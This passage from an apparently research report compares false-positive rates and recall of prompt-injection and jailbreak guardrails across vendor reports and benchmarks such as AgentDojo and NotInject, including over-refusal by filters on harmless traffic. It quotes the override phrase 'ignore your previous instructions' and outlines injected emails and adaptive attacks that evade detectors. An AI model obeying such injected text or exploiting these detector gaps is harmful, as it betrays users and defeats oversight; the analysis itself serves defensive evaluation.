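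The Google figures also use a different definition of a false positive. Sadowski and colleagues define an "effective false positive" as any report that a user chooses not to act on, even if the report is correct. By that standard, a guardrail that correctly flags a website's harmless note to AI summarisers has still raised a false alarm if the analyst closes the alert without acting on it. The not-useful rate only approximates this measure. It leaves out developers who ignore a warning without clicking anything, which biases it downward, and those who fix the problem in their own editor, which biases it upward.

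### A log entry and a block need different budgets

Google sets a different limit for each place where a warning appears. Warnings in code review, which a developer can ignore, must stay under 10% effective false positives. A check that stops the program from building must have a rate of "essentially zero". Results with higher false-positive rates can go into an overnight report if a dedicated team sifts through them.

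The cost method explains this pattern. Suppose that at the example company a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a wasted log entry but only ten times as much as a wrongly stopped task. The cheapest FPR in the cost table is then 1% for logging and 0.01% for stopping. A single budget of 0.1% would be too strict for logging and too loose for stopping. The company can run the same detector with two thresholds, logging everything above the lower one and stopping the task only above the higher one. This calculation slightly overstates the value of logging, because a log entry prevents the loss only if someone reads it in time.

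The acceptable rate also depends on the stakes of the individual action. Elkan's card example assumes that refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank \$20 in customer annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one gains it \$20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. With those figures, the bank should refuse a \$100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a \$5,000 payment when it exceeds 2.3%. Similarly, a guardrail should block an agent's money transfer at a lower level of suspicion than a lookup of opening hours.

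*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper by economists, starts from the same base-rate problem as Axelsson. Acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them all makes the system useless. The paper derives a policy in between, which sets how long a company should wait after a signal before acting on it. The best policy is hard to put into practice, so the paper also analyses a simpler, short-sighted one, which did better in simulations than common rules such as acting after a fixed number of signals.

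Waiting helps because several signals together are stronger evidence than one. Suppose one session in 10,000 is under attack and each signal is as informative as a flag from the example detector. The chance of an attack is 0.8% after one signal, 39% after a second, independent signal, and 98% after a third. Two flags on copies of the same web page are not independent, so real gains would be smaller. Agents leave much less time to wait than the human intruders in that model, because an agent that has read an injected email may forward the mailbox in its next step. Waiting for a second signal therefore makes sense while the agent is only reading, but much less sense once it is about to send something.

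## What false-positive rates do deployed guardrails run at?

Few companies publish the false-positive rates of their deployed guardrails. Published rates for injection guardrails range from about 0.2% to 22%, while the example company calculated that its budgets were 0.003% to 0.1%. Anthropic has reported a rate of 0.05% for a jailbreak filter, which has a narrower job because it looks only for help with a few kinds of weapon. Nearly all of these figures come from the systems' developers.

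### Injection guardrails on ordinary data

One of the oldest and most useful figures comes from Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that works a web browser by reading screenshots and clicking. A separate monitor watches the screen and pauses the task if it suspects a prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal runs, a false-positive rate of 0.34%. It caught 76 of 77 injection attempts (99%) from red-teaming sessions, in which testers deliberately attack a system. The one it missed was a borderline case that didn't fool Operator.

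OpenAI also reports 90% precision for the monitor, which implies about eight false alarms alongside the 76 attacks it caught in the test set. At the example company's base rate, precision would be just under 3%.

If false alarms were independent, OpenAI's monitor would pause about 15% of harmless tasks that run to 50 screens. The real share is probably lower because false alarms tend to cluster. After a red-teaming session found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day, but it didn't report how the change affected false positives.

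Guardrails also raise false positives on business data, where ordinary names and labels can look like commands. StackOne sells connectors that let agents read personnel, recruitment and sales systems, and its Defender product screens the data they return. Dingeto reports in *Detection Isn't the Hard Part* that StackOne cut Defender's FPR on its own connector data from about 7% to about 0.2%. The early version wrongly flagged text such as "restrictAbsenceEdit", a setting in the personnel system Workday, and "Delete Test Field", an administrator's label. At 7% per output, a guardrail that stopped a task at the first flag would interrupt 77% of the example company's harmless tasks.

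StackOne first retrained its classifier on harmless text that resembles attacks, including connector records, emails, text in several languages and build logs, which lowered the false-positive rate to about 1.7%. It then put a small filter in front of the classifier to skip fields that hold only identifiers, timestamps or version strings. The filter skips about 45% of fields and lowered the rate to about 0.2%. It is off by default in the package that customers install themselves, so their rate starts nearer to 1.7%.

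This is a vendor's test of its own product, and it used only 940 payloads. A rate of 0.2% is therefore about two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.8%. On a public collection of business-software responses that StackOne had not used for training, the rate was about 0.9%, which is probably a better guide for a company with different software. Dingeto gives no recall for any version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better detection and how much from flagging less.

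### Jailbreak filters before and after tuning

Anthropic has published an unusually full record of tuning a guardrail against live traffic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are jailbreak filters trained on examples generated from a set of written rules, or constitution. They block attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they don't look for injections in tool outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early prototype, for which they put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They called that rate impractically high.

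They then expanded the rules on what counts as harmless, varied the training data more and reset the thresholds. For the thresholds they used the Neyman-Pearson approach with three limits at once:

- false positives on multi-turn chats rose by at most 0.5 percentage points
- false positives on single-turn queries stayed at or below 5%
- false positives on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, rose by at most 5 points

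With these improvements, a filter for the same range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. A version for chemical weapons alone raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic described this increase, about 19 conversations, as not statistically significant. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the filter. The fall from 44% to 1.74% came from better training and tuning, since both filters covered the same range of weapons, but part of the further fall to 0.38 points probably came from covering fewer weapons.

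Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a successor in a shadow deployment (monitor-only mode) on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. A low-compute first check on the model's internal activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges.

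Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That comparison is unreliable because the older figure is an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the newer one is a share of all queries, attacks included. If the conversations averaged eight queries and flags were independent, 0.05% per query would be about 0.4% per conversation, and the drop would disappear. That is an extreme case, since flags tend to cluster in the same conversations.

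In a closer comparison, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and found that it refused 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's 0.05% is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system takes much less compute to run than either. Testers also found serious vulnerabilities in it less often, although its rate is based on only one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The four refusal rates come from filters guarding different models, so differences in traffic may explain some of the variation.

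An injection guardrail probably can't match these rates, because emails, manuals and web pages are full of harmless instructions, whereas most chat has nothing to do with weapons. Even the jailbreak filter's false positives weren't spread evenly among its users, and Sharma and colleagues saw them rise more noticeably on chemistry questions.

### Rates fixed in advance on a test set

Other developers choose the FPR first and report recall at that rate. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis et al., 2025) does this for Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier that Meta released for screening user prompts and tool outputs. At a 1% FPR, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks in a private English test set and the smaller one caught 88.7%. Meta uses the LlamaFirewall framework in production, but these are benchmark results, and independent tests are a better guide to recall elsewhere.

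The original Prompt Guard caught 21.2% at the same FPR. Part of the improvement came from narrowing what the detector looks for. The first version was designed to flag any attempt to redirect a model, but it had no information about what the user wanted, so it produced too many false positives. Its successor targets explicit jailbreak techniques, such as "ignore previous instructions". An email with a polite request for an agent to forward the mailbox may use none of these techniques, so recall on injections may be lower than the 97.5% measured on jailbreaks.

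For subtler attacks, Meta offers AlignmentCheck, an experimental guardrail in which a large language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether they still serve the user's goal. On Meta's own benchmark, it caught over 80% of attacks with an FPR below 4%. Meta also replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of 97 agent tasks, and counted a successful harmless run as a failure if the guardrail flagged it. The drop in success therefore shows how often the guardrail flagged those runs.

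| Guardrail | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed | Successful harmless runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% | none |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% | 9.7% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% | 10.6% |

The last column is calculated from the change in completed tasks. With the guardrails combined, users lose about one in ten of the jobs their agents would otherwise have finished, more than twice the 4% figure. Chennabasappa and colleagues call the combined loss modest, and it is modest in percentage points.

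OpenAI's figures for its Guardrails library show how much recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) can vary. One of the library's checks uses a language model to judge whether a tool call or tool output fits the user's request. An earlier edition of OpenAI's documentation page, *Prompt Injection Detection*, reports that the default judge, GPT-4.1 mini, has a recall of 98.6% at a 1% FPR. Another edition of the page reports a recall of zero for the same model at the same FPR.

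The test data changed between the two. The earlier set had 500 attacks and 500 harmless examples, all synthetic. The later set, taken from AgentDojo runs, had 1,486 attacks and only 97 harmless examples. With 97 examples, one false alarm is an FPR of 1.03%, so a 1% limit allows none. OpenAI's precision figures imply that the judge scored about two harmless examples as high as most of the attacks, so a threshold low enough to catch those attacks also flags both examples and exceeds the limit. At an FPR of about 2%, the judge catches at least 95% of the attacks. A buyer would reject a detector that may be quite good if they saw only the zero, and would probably expect too much of it if they saw only the 98.6%.

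### Attack results without a false-positive rate

OpenAI disclosed less about Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mentions several automated monitors and filters against injection without giving their recall, precision or FPR. For the agent's biology safeguards, OpenAI did publish recall, which VentureBeat reports as 96% for a topic classifier and 84% for a second monitor that looks for weapons-related content.

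More recent results tend to measure how often attacks succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when the attack comes through the chat and higher ones when it comes through tools and outside content. In February 2026 Anthropic reported results by type of agent, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, VentureBeat reports that attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

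These results measure the combined protection a buyer gets from the model's own resistance and its guardrails, but not how much harmless work the guardrails interrupted. A guardrail could reduce the attack success rate to zero by stopping every task.

### What customers can adjust

Buyers can rarely set an FPR directly. Some products instead let them set a threshold on the detector's score. The example configuration in OpenAI's Guardrails library sets this threshold to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but OpenAI doesn't give an FPR for that value, so a customer who copies it doesn't know what rate to expect. Galileo, which sells tools for monitoring AI applications, also offers configurable score thresholds and advises customers to track false positives themselves.

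A default threshold can be a poor choice even on ordinary test data. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compares early injection detectors, including the open-source tools LLM Guard and Vigil. In one set-up that used a GPT model, replacing the threshold of 0.9 with a calculated one raised recall from 63.8% to 86.8%, while the FPR rose only slightly. LLM Guard catches more attacks when it scores a prompt sentence by sentence, but it also flags more harmless prompts, as expected when each sentence is another chance for a false positive.

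Lakera Guard, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor use named sensitivity levels instead. The vendor decides which score each name stands for and can adjust it when the detector changes, which saves the customer some work. But the names only rank the settings. "High" could mean that the guardrail flags anything slightly suspicious, which raises the FPR, or only what it is highly confident about, which lowers it. To compare a level with a budget, a customer needs the FPR measured at that level and a description of the harmless data used to measure it.

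Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shields lets customers choose between annotating suspicious content and blocking it. With annotation, customers decide how their application handles flagged content, which changes the effect of a false positive but not the number of false positives.

Customers can also suppress alerts after detection. Splunk, whose software collects and searches security logs, publishes a rule for spotting injections in traffic between models and tools. The rule's filter for known false positives is empty by default, so every customer has to write its own exclusions. Each exclusion also suppresses alerts for real attacks that match it.

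### Why the figures cannot be ranked

prodnull's *Evaluation Results* reports that a small open-source tool wrongly blocked 3.8% of 234 harmless samples and wrongly warned about another 18.4%. Its developer could fairly state its FPR as 3.8% or 22.2%, depending on whether a warning counts. The table below compares it with the other systems. The last three rows are jailbreak filters.

| Source and system | What it screens | What a flag does | False positives | Recall | Test data | Date |
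|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Operator monitor | browser screens | pauses the task | 0.34% | 99% | 13,704 harmless screens; 77 attacks | January 2025 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent monitors | not specified | not specified | none given | none given | none given | July 2025 |
| Chennabasappa and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | prompts and tool outputs | can drop the text | 1%, fixed in advance | 97.5% | private English jailbreak set | April 2025 |
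| Chennabasappa and colleagues, AlignmentCheck | the agent's reasoning and actions | can stop the task | under 4% | over 80% | 300 harmless and 300 attacked scenarios | April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Guardrails library | tool calls and outputs | triggers a tripwire | 1%, fixed in advance | 0% or 98.6% | 97 or 500 harmless examples | undated |
| Dingeto, StackOne Defender | connector payloads | can block the payload | about 0.2% | none given | 940 harmless payloads | undated |
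| prodnull, combined checks | text samples | warns or blocks | 22.2%, of which 3.8% blocked | 80.5% | 234 harmless and 185 attack samples | undated |
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | chat inputs and outputs | refuses | 44% of all traffic | none given | Claude.ai traffic | January 2025 |
| Sharma and colleagues, chemical-weapons version | chat inputs and outputs | refuses | 0.38 points added | over 95%, including the model's own refusals | 5,000 conversations; 5,681 jailbreak attempts | January 2025 |
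| Cunningham and colleagues, successor | whole exchanges | would refuse | 0.05% of all queries | none given | one month of traffic | January 2026 |

Guardrails' false-positive rates are measured in different units, and converting them to the same unit can change their ranking. StackOne's 0.2% for Defender is per payload, while AlignmentCheck's ceiling of 4% is per task. Over 20 independent payloads, Defender's rate comes to a false alarm in 3.9% of tasks, almost the same as AlignmentCheck's ceiling. The Operator monitor's 0.34% per screen would come to about 6.5% over 20 independent screens, which is above that ceiling. Anthropic's reported 0.4% for auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, is per action the agent proposes.

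The harmless samples differ at least as much. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) is a study based on a game in which players try to talk a model into revealing a password. It tested the same defences on ordinary prompts and on borderline ones that the researchers wrote to be difficult, and reports significantly higher false-positive rates on the borderline set. The underlying model mattered too. One defence wrongly blocked 3.2% of ordinary prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and none with GPT-4o mini, partly because the older model was worse at telling a harmless request from an attack.

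StackOne's figures show the same effect within one product. With identical settings, Defender's FPR was about 0.1% on ordinary conversations, 0.2% on StackOne's own connector data and 0.9% on unfamiliar business data. That ninefold spread is wider than the gap between Defender's 0.2% and the Operator monitor's 0.34%, so either product could easily have the lower rate, depending on whose harmless data a buyer tests them on.

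## How much detection is left when false positives are kept rare?

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another. Recall at a low false-positive rate depends heavily on which attacks and harmless texts the tester chooses, and the usual summary scores hide most of this variation. A few recent detectors catch most injections in simulated agent tasks at a 1% false-positive rate, but the tests are too small to show whether they would still do so at the 0.003% to 0.1% that the example company needs by its own calculations.

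### The left end of the ROC curve

A ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so strict that the detector flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A detector that flags items at random follows the diagonal, so at a 1% FPR it catches 1% of attacks. A deployment with a 1% false-positive budget can use only the leftmost hundredth of the plot, and one with a 0.1% budget can use only the leftmost thousandth.

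The area under the curve (AUC) averages recall over every FPR from 0 to 100%, including all the rates that no company would accept:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 r(f)\,df$$

The part of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate is below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUC. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score higher than every attack and the other 98% score lower. The AUC is 0.98, which looks excellent, but a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless texts catches no attacks.

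According to Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, most evaluations of injection detectors report a single score, typically F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Like precision, F1 changes with the base rate. A detector with 98% recall and a 2% FPR has an F1 of 0.98 on a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts. On the example company's traffic, the same detector would catch 98 injections a day and raise 19,998 false alarms, and its F1 would be 0.01. Its accuracy is 98% in both cases. Shire and Kim's best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on a test set where just over half of the prompts were attacks, but with one attack per 1,000 prompts its precision would be 7%.

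AUC can also mislead in practice. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda compared detectors based on word counts, sentence meaning, hand-written rules and fine-tuned language models. One hybrid, which passed uncertain prompts to a second model, had an AUC of 0.91 and an accuracy of 87% on prompts from the same sources as its training data, but its recall at a 1% FPR was zero.

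That test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single one scoring above every attack could have caused the zero recall. But the hybrid also caught no attacks on another set with 1,993 harmless prompts, where a 1% limit allows 19 false alarms.

Akinrele and Gowda suspect that much of the problem is poor calibration, meaning scores that don't match real probabilities, though they didn't test this. Poor calibration can't be the explanation for a single detector, because recall at a fixed FPR depends only on how the detector ranks texts, and rescaling the scores doesn't change the ranking. Shire and Kim recalibrated their own detectors and roughly halved the calibration error, but harmless prompts that had outscored attacks still outscored them. Recalibration might help a hybrid, which merges scores from two models, because rescaling one model's scores can change the combined ranking.

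### Early tests for false positives

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) made an early case for judging injection detectors at low false-positive rates, applying Axelsson's 1999 reasoning to a new kind of detector. They argued that many existing detectors weren't suitable for deployment. They built a benchmark containing both conversations and text structured the way applications pass it to a model, then trained a detector that did significantly better than earlier ones at low false-positive rates.

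Slightly earlier, *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for over-defence, which is a detector's tendency to flag harmless text because it resembles an attack. All the prompts in NotInject are harmless but contain words typical of attacks, such as "ignore", so every flag is a false positive. To build the set, its developers looked for words that occur much more often in injections than in ordinary text, removed irrelevant ones and kept 113. A language model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words.

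*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject to test safety classifiers. The false-positive rate of one, Granite, rose from 1.8% on prompts with one trigger word to 10.6% on prompts with three, while the paper's own classifier, LLaDA-Guard, flagged nothing. Because NotInject has only 339 prompts, zero false alarms are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9% on similar prompts. A classifier that never flags anything would also produce zero false alarms.

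### Fifteen detectors on replayed tool outputs

In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (October 2026), Zhuowen Liu asked whether benchmark scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. To measure false positives, Liu needed tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu therefore ran the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo includes for each of its 97 tasks, with no language model choosing the calls and no attack planted, and recorded the 339 outputs exactly as an agent would have received them. The same procedure on 675 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, produced another 1,533 outputs.

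Liu planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from its clean version as injected. An earlier attempt searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo rewraps long passages, so the search missed every instance of one common multi-line attack and labelled those outputs harmless. Detectors that correctly flagged them would have been charged with false positives.

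The NotInject researchers designed PIGuard to reduce over-defence, but at its default threshold it flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs, because the agent then loses the data or has to stop. PIGuard blocked 59.8% of tasks by this measure. With about 3.5 outputs per task, independent flags would have blocked around 70%, so the false alarms were somewhat clustered in certain tasks.

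In one of the blocked tasks, a user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns "Password updated." PIGuard scores that message 1.00, the top of its scale.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can remove nearly all detection. On a set of 585 harmless and 432 injected AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard caught 73.1% of attacks at its default threshold, with a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%. At an FPR of 1%, it caught 2.1%, about twice as many as random flagging would. Its AUC on the same outputs was 0.83. On BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions, PIGuard caught 95.1% at the same 1% FPR.

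The table shows seven of the 15 detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three use the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on that benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless outputs flagged, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, AgentDojo | Recall at 1% FPR, τ-bench | Recall at 1% FPR, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
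| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, led both agent benchmarks. If the example company's traffic resembled AgentDojo and the company set the FPR at 1%, Horizon-Labs would catch 82 of the day's 100 injections and PIGuard would catch two. Each would also raise 9,999 false alarms. On this evidence, the choice of detector matters far more than how PIGuard's threshold is set.

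The recall figures probably overstate how well the detectors would perform in use, because Liu picked each threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure the FPR, while a company has to pick its threshold in advance. A 1% limit on 585 outputs also allows only five false alarms, so the results are sensitive to a few odd records. For one of the language models that Liu tested as a judge, the 95% interval for recall on AgentDojo ran from 27% to 75%.

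Recall can't rise as the FPR falls, so at 0.05% Horizon-Labs would catch at most 82.2% in the same test, and possibly much less. It raised no false alarms on 339 AgentDojo outputs, but that doesn't show that it meets a 0.05% budget. Adaptive attackers, who rewrite an injection until it gets past a particular detector, would lower the recall figures here and in the other studies.

Liu, the paper's only author, used Anthropic's Claude to write the code, run the experiments and draft the text. The scripts are public, so other researchers can check the results.

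### Why false-positive behaviour transferred and detection did not

Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too. Liu compared the detectors' rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of detectors in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67 for false-positive rates, which means that about five pairs in six were in the same order. Rankings by recall at a 1% FPR agreed less, with a correlation of 0.28 between the agent benchmarks and 0.01 between AgentDojo and BIPIA.

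The likely reason is that an FPR depends only on the detector and harmless text, and the harmless tool outputs in both agent benchmarks are mostly records, lists and short confirmations. A detector that mistakes one kind of record for a command will often mistake another. Recall also depends on the attacks, which differed greatly between the two benchmarks. Those in AgentDojo address the model openly, with phrases like "ignore your previous instructions". For τ-bench, Liu added attacks from a separate collection, InjecAgent, to the names of products that the agent looks up. Prismor, whose developers had trained it on injections typed as prompts, caught 72% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 15% of those in τ-bench.

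PIGuard's training data includes 1,116 complete inputs from BIPIA, which supports this explanation and helps explain the 95.1%. Liu's main BIPIA test left out the attack strings from the half of BIPIA that PIGuard had trained on, but the remaining strings came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of emails and tables.

PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but only as short prompts. When those attacks appeared inside τ-bench's product records, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried them, compared with 55.8% for the nine attacks that weren't in its training data. Training on an attack's wording didn't help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no text from either benchmark in the parts of Horizon-Labs's training data that he could check. The evidence is still thin because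 only these two detectors had enough published information to audit.

Only the rankings transferred reliably. ProtectAI v2's FPR more than doubled from AgentDojo to τ-bench, and Prismor's rose sevenfold. Low rates on ordinary prose did not predict low rates on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs. Measuring false positives requires no attacks, so a company can easily test a candidate detector on its own tool outputs before deploying it.

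The format of an output also affects its score. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo records, PIGuard's FPR at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, with almost no change in recall. But at an FPR of 1%, removing the field names raised recall only from 2.1% to 3.0%.

### Harmless prompts about security

The harmless records in AgentDojo that detectors flagged by mistake contain no instructions. Shire and Kim studied a harder kind of harmless text, prompts that discuss security, system prompts or instructions to a model. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts, about half of them attacks, and tested them alongside four existing ones. The best of their three was a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa-v3, which they trained five times from different random starting points.

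The detector with the F1 of 0.988 mentioned earlier flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had selected by topic from three public collections of chats and instructions. A simpler word-count detector scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking at 0.85. Mislabelled prompts can't account for much of this, because in a blind check of 200 prompts from the wider stress set, two annotators agreed about whether the text was harmless in 199 cases.

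Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for their three detectors and found none, in any training run, that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the 872 prompts. The DeBERTa detector's lowest FPR with an F1 above 0.95 averaged 22.6%. In one run, 32.1% of the harmless prompts in the wider stress set scored above 0.9 and only about 5% scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving the threshold within that range changed very little.

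The F1 requirement makes the result look slightly worse than it is. Even with no false alarms, an F1 of 0.95 needs a recall of at least 90.5%, and some companies would accept lower recall. Shire and Kim's DistilBERT detector, a smaller model, could reach an FPR of 5% on the full stress set with 78.9% recall. But they had to use the stress set's own labels to find the threshold for this, which a company couldn't do with live traffic.

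When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, the DeBERTa detector's recall was 98.4%. The choice of harmless texts alone can therefore make the same detector look almost perfect or unusable.

The 872 prompts are a stress set, so 31.4% doesn't estimate the FPR on live traffic. If 1% of a company's harmless prompts were about these topics and the rest were ordinary, the detector's overall FPR would be about 1.5%. At 10%, it would be 4.3%. In both cases, people who work on security or write prompts for a living would have nearly a third of their harmless requests flagged.

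Extra training examples sharply reduced false positives only on test prompts that resembled them. The stress set also includes 600 prompts that Shire and Kim wrote. After they added 419 harmless prompts in a similar style to the training data, the DeBERTa detector's FPR on their own prompts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the 872 prompts from public collections, it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A good result on a purpose-built set such as NotInject may likewise reflect training on similar sentences, so it doesn't guarantee a low FPR on text from elsewhere.

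Akinrele and Gowda saw a similar reversal with LLM Guard's injection scanner. On a test that used NotInject for its harmless half, the scanner caught none of the attacks at a 1% FPR and 0.3% at a 5% FPR. On a more conventional injection benchmark, it had higher recall at both rates than the trained detectors they compared it with, but its recall was still only 33% at a 5% FPR. The two tests also used different attacks, so trigger words may not explain the whole gap.

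Their results also show that the detector with the best F1 is not necessarily the best at a low FPR. On the NotInject test, a simple word-count model had a higher macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless prompts) than a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, 0.81 compared with 0.73. At a 1% FPR, however, DeBERTa caught 35% of attacks and the word-count model caught 23%. The ranking at that FPR is very uncertain, because DeBERTa's recall varied by about 19 points between three training runs.

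### Giving the detector the user's question

Some text is ambiguous unless the detector knows what the user wanted. *PIShield* (2025) acknowledges that harmless instructions in a document can trigger its detector and are often hard to distinguish from injected ones. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in a disk software manual but not in a news article. An obvious remedy is to show the detector the user's question along with the document.

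In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) tested how much detection is left when false positives are kept rare in systems that retrieve documents to answer questions. Rai trained a small language model, secureRAG, to read the question and the retrieved document and decide whether the document contained an attack.

| What the detector saw | Recall | FPR |
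|---|---|---|
| Document and the user's question | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| Document only | 98.7% | 3.8% |
| Document and an unrelated question | 99.0% | 8.5% |

Among the test's 342 clearly harmless documents, hiding the question added about four false alarms, which could easily be chance. Using the wrong question added about 20, which is harder to attribute to chance. The detector clearly uses the question, but there is only weak evidence that the right question reduces false positives. All of the text was synthetic, and the same generator produced the training and test examples.

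Rai also placed 120 instructions in two documents each, one where the instruction was harmless and one where it was an attack. secureRAG judged both documents correctly for 75% of the instructions, compared with 54% for a ProtectAI classifier that didn't see the question. The text around the instruction also differed between the two documents, so some of secureRAG's advantage may come from reading that text better. The labels were also disputable, since a second, larger model that checked them disagreed with at least one in roughly half of the pairs.

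Liu got a worse result by including the user's request in the input to Sheltron, a detector that accepts the request, although its documentation doesn't describe this use. On AgentDojo, AUC favored the change, rising from 0.86 to 0.91, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. On τ-bench, the share of harmless outputs flagged at the default threshold rose from 4.4% to 69.7%.

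General-purpose language models made better use of the user's request. Liu gave two of them, with seven and eight billion parameters, the request and one tool output, and asked whether the output was meant to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. At a 1% FPR, they caught 54% to 78% of injections on the agent benchmarks. That beats most of the 15 detectors but not the best ones, and takes far more computation per output. On BIPIA they caught at most 15%, perhaps because Liu's question was about unrequested actions and many BIPIA attacks only change the answer.

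### How Prompt Guard 2 gets such different results

Prompt Guard 2's recall ranges from 97.5% to 10.4% across the published tests of its larger version.

| Tester | Attacks | Operating point | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chennabasappa and colleagues (Meta) | private English jailbreak set | 1% FPR | 97.5% |
| Liu | AgentDojo | 1% FPR | 69.4% |
| Liu | τ-bench with InjecAgent attacks | 1% FPR | 57.9% |
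| Shire and Kim | mixed injection prompts | default threshold | 36.9% |
| Liu | BIPIA | 1% FPR | 10.4% |

Differences between the attacks probably explain most of the range. Meta's own test consists of jailbreaks, which this version targets. AgentDojo's attacks use similar language, with open commands to the model. Many of BIPIA's attacks ask for an unrelated harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of those, but no other detector or judge caught more than 39%.

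Shire and Kim's 36.9% detection rate also reflects a strict threshold. Their reported F1 of 0.539 implies an FPR below 0.2% on ordinary prompts, so a looser threshold would probably have caught more attacks while keeping the FPR within 1%. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 15.2% of harmless prompts in their security-related stress set. At the default threshold, it flagged 0.6% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs. A buyer who read only one of these results could conclude that the detector is excellent, that it misses too many attacks, or that it raises too many false alarms.

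Rai reports that Prompt-Guard-86M caught 90% of attacks but flagged 69% of harmless documents. This is the original Prompt Guard, which is easy to confuse with the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 because both are labelled 86M.

ProtectAI v2's results also vary widely between tests. It caught 88.8% of attacks at a 7% FPR in Rai's test, but only 0.5% at a 1% FPR on AgentDojo, where random flagging would have caught about 1%. LLM Guard uses the same classifier, so its mixed results on the NotInject test and the conventional benchmark also apply to ProtectAI v2.

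### What partial recall is worth

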